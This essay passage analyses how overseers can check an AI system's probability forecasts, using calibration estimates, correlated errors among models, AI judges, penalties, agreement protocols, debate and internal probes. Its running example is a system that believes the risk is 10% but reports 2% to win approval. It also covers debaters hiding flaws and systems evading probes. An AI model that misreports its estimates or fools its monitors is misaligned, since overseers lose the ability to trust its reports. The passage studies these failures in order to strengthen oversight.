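Questions that resolved before the system's training ended can also make its record look better than it should. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for probabilities on 254 questions from a prediction market. The large commercial models appeared to have a 35.8% advantage over the small ones, but that advantage shrank to 8.9% on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended.

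### Judging calibration without outcomes

Collecting outcomes is slow and expensive, so an overseer might ask the system to assess its own calibration, or ask another AI system to do it. Wang (2026), an independent researcher, argues in the preprint *The Verification Tax* that no such method can be reliable in the worst case.

The proof compares two worlds in which the system gives the same answers. The system is perfectly calibrated in the first, while in the second its calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency, is δ. A method that estimates this error without using outcomes must return the same figure, v, in both worlds. The estimate is wrong by v in the first and by at least δ − v in the second. These two amounts add up to at least δ, so one of them is at least δ/2.

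Suppose a system always reports 90% confidence. Its calibration error is 0 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.9 if it is never right. A method that estimates this error without outcome data could be off by 0.45 if its estimate is 0.45, and by more if its estimate is anything else.

Wang's proof shows that no such method can be right in both of two worlds that look the same. It doesn't establish the stronger claim Wang also makes, that for every possible calibration error, there is a case the method misjudges by at least half. For example, a method that always answers 0.1 is exactly right whenever the true error is 0.1.

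The argument assumes that the outcomes could be related in any way to the information the method uses, as long as the gap changes smoothly with the stated probability. That assumption is often too pessimistic. Suppose a system gives 60% to each of many events and 60% to each of their opposites. Exactly half of these statements must be true, so we can tell that its calibration error is 0.1 before any outcome is known. Similarly, an AI judge that can do arithmetic can check another system's sums, in effect supplying the outcomes itself. The result applies most strongly when the system's answers are coherent and no one else knows the truth, which unfortunately describes the 2% forecast quite well.

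Outcomes don't remove the difficulty entirely. When the overseer tests cases as they come, Wang finds that the error in estimating calibration is of the order of

(Lε/m)^(1/3),

where m is the number of cases with known outcomes, ε is the system's error rate, and L limits how fast the gap can change as the stated probability changes. With L = 1 and an error rate of 15%, this is about 0.084 for 250 questions and 0.022 for 14,042. Cutting the error in half takes eight times as many cases.

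When a system is rarely wrong, its overseer needs to detect smaller gaps. By the formula, the estimation error falls with the system's error rate ε, but detecting a gap as large as ε still takes at least on the order of 1/ε cases, or about 1,000 for a system that is wrong once in 1,000. The overseer can do better by choosing which confidence levels to test. On 2,000 questions from a broad exam, this brought the estimation error below 0.01 for all three models that Wang tried.

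### Second opinions from similar systems

The overseer can also ask a second AI system. Suppose that the overseer's t for the first system is 0.9, and that the second will always confirm an honest 2%. If the first system is misreporting, the second will say 2% only if it misreports too. If the second misreports in 10% of the cases where the first does, its agreement raises t to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.989 and lowers the estimate from 2.8% to 2.1%. If it misreports in 80% of those cases, its agreement lowers the estimate only to 2.7%. The value of the second opinion therefore depends on how often the second system misreports when the first does.

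Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both answered incorrectly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that would be expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

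The overlap was even greater on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the overseer would have had to know which one to believe.

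Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the problem for numerical estimates. They gave 15 openly available models 529 questions that call for rough estimates of a quantity, and collected 2.51 million answers. They measured errors in powers of ten, since the true answers ranged from tiny fractions to astronomical numbers. Two answers from the same model had errors with a correlation of 0.906, and two from different models had a correlation of 0.591. By the formula for the equivalent number of independent sources, 30 answers from one model are worth 1.10, and 30 from different models are worth

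30/(1 + 29 × 0.591) = 1.65.

Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. If its answers to each question had been unbiased, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

Part of the shared error seems to come from a shared prior. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if pulling every answer towards about a million. An overseer could correct for this bias, but it typically explained only 17% of the error common to a model's answers to the same question. Most of the models were small, so larger ones might share fewer errors, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest the opposite.

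The evidence for forecasts of events is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

That conclusion goes too far. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so whatever no forecaster could have known counts as a shared error. Take the earlier example of an event with even odds and two calibrated sources with separate evidence, each reporting 80% or 20%. Each error has a variance of 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, and the covariance of the two errors is

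0.0324 − 0.09 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.1024.

The correlation is 0.64, even though the sources' evidence is independent given the outcome. A figure of 0.77 shows some overlap, but much less than it seems to. (The correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.)

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions to test how much a dissimilar model adds. Their score gives 0 points for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model, but leaving it out of the best team lowered the score by about 1.7 points, because its forecasts were less like the others'. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, since each could largely replace the other. With so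 few questions, the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

Similarity also matters when one AI system marks another's answers. If both make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models are with a formula of the form

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

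The correction for chance is necessary because accurate models often agree just because they are both right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, the formula gives 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives every answer, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

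Goel and colleagues found that, across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After allowing for the models' accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. An overseer who replaces a judge with a stronger one may therefore get better marking but a less independent check.

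### Penalizing misreports

Penalties could give the system a reason to be honest in the present case, but ordinary scoring gives it only a weak one. Suppose the system estimates a 10% chance of an accident but reports 2%. Its expected Brier loss rises by only (0.10 − 0.02)² = 0.0064. The system does better by misreporting if winning approval is worth more to it than avoiding that increase.

A larger penalty deters misreporting only if the misreport can be detected. If a misreport gains the source g and the overseer will catch it with probability d, the penalty has to be more than g/d. A misreport with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught therefore needs a penalty of more than 1,000 times the gain. If the estimate concerns a catastrophe, there may be nobody left afterwards to impose the penalty.

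The penalty also has to influence the system at the moment it reports. A developer can penalize bad forecasts in training, but this affects the system's behavior on new questions only as far as the system treats them like the training questions. The penalty therefore relies on the same resemblance between cases as a track record does. And if the system's forecasts can influence events, a penalty for being wrong also rewards the system for making its forecasts come true.

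### Exchanging estimates until they agree

An overseer who can't find t from a single report can ask the system for more. The request that needs the least access is for a second estimate, made after the system is given the overseer's. Roth's lecture slides, *Task Specific Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of a doctor and an AI system that take turns estimating the risk of an operation. The system has the patient's past diagnoses and blood type, while the doctor can see how the patient looks and behaves. The system first estimates 20% and the doctor 40%. The system then revises its estimate to 34% and the doctor revises to 32%, which is close enough for them to stop.

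The theory behind this began with Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem. It says that if two Bayesians start from the same correct prior, and each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, then their estimates must be equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis later showed that if there are finitely many possible states of the world, taking turns to announce estimates leads to agreement in a finite number of rounds.

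Few doctors are perfect Bayesians, and nobody has a complete prior over everything an AI system might know. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces both assumptions with a form of calibration that the overseer can check against outcomes. For example, the doctor's replies must be calibrated across all the days on which the system opened with about 20%. The same must hold for every other opening estimate and for every later round, with the two parties taking turns.

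This is enough to force agreement. Write p for one party's estimate, q for the other's reply and Y for the outcome. If the reply is calibrated given p, then

E[(q − Y)²] = E[(p − Y)²] − E[(q − p)²].

As with a single source's revisions, the expected squared error falls by the average squared change. If the doctor replies with 10% on half of the days when the system's estimate is 20%, and with 30% on the other half, the expected squared error on those days falls from 0.16 to 0.15. Whenever the two estimates still differ by more than ε on at least a share δ of days, the exchange lowers the error by at least δε². The error starts at 1 at most, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. For differences of 10 percentage points on 10% of days, the limit is 1,000 rounds, but the doctor's example suggests that a few may be enough in practice.

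*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) builds on this with protocols in which each party learns only from its own data and sends only predictions. How much they communicate doesn't depend on how many features of the case each party can see.

Agreement is weak evidence for an overseer because it is easy to fake. If the doctor's estimates are calibrated, the system can meet the calibration requirement by repeating the doctor's last estimate, even if it has no evidence of its own. Two honest parties can also agree too soon, like the two sources that each saw one coin and kept announcing 50%. The calibration requirement applies to long runs of similar cases, so an overseer can learn little from it about a single product.

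Agreement between AI systems is even weaker evidence. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of models see each other's answers and revise their own over three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error the answers shared fell by about 1%. Models that revised their answers without seeing any others did at least as well.

### Asking for an argument the overseer can check

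The overseer could instead ask why the risk is 2% and check parts of the answer. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a person who questions an AI system about a claim without seeing the system's internals. The person accepts the claim only after it passes enough checks, and rejects it as soon as it fails one.

Suppose each check has at least a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the system replies. A false claim then has at most a 1/2⁵ ≈ 3% chance of passing five checks. More checks reduce this chance, but they also give a tired or confused person more opportunities to reject a true claim by mistake. If the person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim has a 90% chance of passing five checks but only a 67% chance of passing 20.

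The method depends on knowing how often a check would catch a false claim. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an organizer checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. If one of 20 requirements is broken, a random check finds it 5% of the time. The organizer would need 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so they should check all 20 requirements instead. For many claims about the future, nobody knows the chance that a check would reveal a mistake.

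Debate puts a second AI system in the role of critic. In the usual form, one system breaks its argument into smaller claims, and its opponent picks one to attack. They continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. A dishonest system can exploit this by breaking a false argument into pieces that are each too hard to check. Its opponent may know the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem and have found it in both theory and experiments.

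In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) change the opponent's task. One system, the prover, breaks the argument into claims, and its opponent, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden a mistake so well that neither system can find it, the estimator can give the claims low probabilities, and the prover won't be able to show that any of those probabilities is wrong.

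Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computation. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if it has a stable argument, one in which small changes to the probabilities of the separate claims have little effect on the conclusion.

Two examples illustrate the idea. If an argument needs all of 100 independent claims to be true, lowering each probability from 100% to 99% reduces the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. If it needs any three of five independent claims, lowering each from 99% to 90% still leaves the conclusion at 99%. The first argument might be perfectly correct, but the estimator can defeat it with slight doubts. The protocol would then reject a true conclusion, which is inconvenient but safer than accepting a false one. (The definition is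 delicate. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities instead of the probability of each claim on its own.)

The proofs about debate describe what two systems would do once training reached an equilibrium, not what any particular training run will produce. They assume that people judge the smallest claims correctly, and they cover yes-or-no questions for which there is an argument that a person could in principle check step by step. "The brake passed this test" may be such a claim, but "the chance of an accident is 2%" isn't unless someone can say what would count as a proof. Debate is therefore better suited to testing the evidence behind a forecast than to testing the forecast itself.

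### Reading internal states

An overseer with access to the model's internals can use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity without changing it. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters to predict whether its answers would turn out to be right. On held-out questions, the probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the model gave an answer a 93% probability, it was right only 70% of the time.

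This is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the model had a better forecast than the one it stated. The probe was no better than the stated probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Sarfati and colleagues also trained the probe on resolved outcomes, which gave it information about the model's usual overconfidence that the stated probabilities lacked. An overseer with the same outcomes could have learned to read 93% as 70% without looking inside the model. In a test on mathematics problems with another model, stated probabilities corrected in this way had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143.

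The probe also depends on new cases being like the old ones. On questions from a sports news site that wasn't in its training data, its calibration error was 0.064, against 0.089 for the stated probabilities. On questions from Al Jazeera, the figures were 0.140 and 0.178. The probe's error was lower in both cases, but on the Al Jazeera questions it was three times as large as before.

Probes may be more useful for finding what influenced a forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the model's prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, but in 107 of those the model's written reasoning didn't change beyond its normal random variation. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107. An overseer who relied on the written reasoning would have missed those articles' influence.

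This experiment can't support Sarfati and colleagues' description of the probes as lie detectors. The probe's reading matched the stated forecast when the written reasoning didn't. In the product example, the stated forecast is false, so the overseer would need a probe whose reading differed from it. Testing that would require a system known to have an internal estimate of 10% and report 2%. A system that had learned to do this might also have learned internal states that the probe misreads.

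### Training for honest prediction

The most demanding thing an overseer can ask for is a say in how developers build the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues for one design, called Scientist AI, which is meant to have no stake in what happens after it answers, and so no reason to report 2% when its evidence supports 10%.

Before training, the developers would rewrite ordinary text as records of who said what. For example, "the product is safe" would become "the manufacturer claimed on this date that the product is safe". They would reserve plain factual statements for things like direct measurements and proofs, and for hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. The system can then treat a claim as evidence to explain instead of learning to repeat it. When asked whether the product is safe, the system should estimate the probability that it is, rather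 than predict what a manufacturer would say.

Training then moves the system's answers towards the correct Bayesian ones for a fixed prior and this fixed set of data. Crucially, nothing in training must depend on the effects of people using the system's answers. Developers can't reward it for forecasts that users like, or even for forecasts that lead to good outcomes. They also can't use the penalties discussed above if those depend on such effects.

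A separate guardrail checks each answer before release. It compares the predicted chance of harm with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by more than a set limit. For example, an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log odds by 0.70, so a limit of 0.5 would block it and a limit of 1 would allow it.

The guardrail uses the same predictor, so the argument also depends on the predictor being unlikely to hide harm. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns should be a tiny fraction of all the ways a predictor could be wrong, and training never rewards them. If harm required 20 separate mistakes, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of making all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. The paper proves that training is unlikely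 to produce a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous predictors are at the start.

The rarity assumption is the hardest to accept, because one underlying mistake can produce 20 wrong answers, even though 20 independent mistakes almost never coincide. The studies of correlated errors show that separately built models often make the same mistakes, so a system could well make similar mistakes on many related questions. Bengio and his co-authors reply in part by limiting their claim to harm from goals that the system might acquire in training, which excludes harm from honest mistakes and from people who misuse honest answers. They also measure harm by the probabilities the data support, so their claim offers no protection against a danger the data don't reveal.

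The paper also does not provide a finished system. It specifies what rewriting the training text must achieve but gives no complete method for doing it. AISI lists several open problems for the approach, including how to choose the prior. Researchers have proposed a training method called GFlowNets for the approach, but another problem on AISI's list is that nobody has an efficient way to measure how close a system trained this way has come to its target.

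If developers solved these problems, an overseer could base t partly on how they had trained the system, which a track record can't reveal. But the overseer would need evidence that the developers had followed the design, because a 2% forecast from a system trained this way would look the same as a 2% forecast from any other system.
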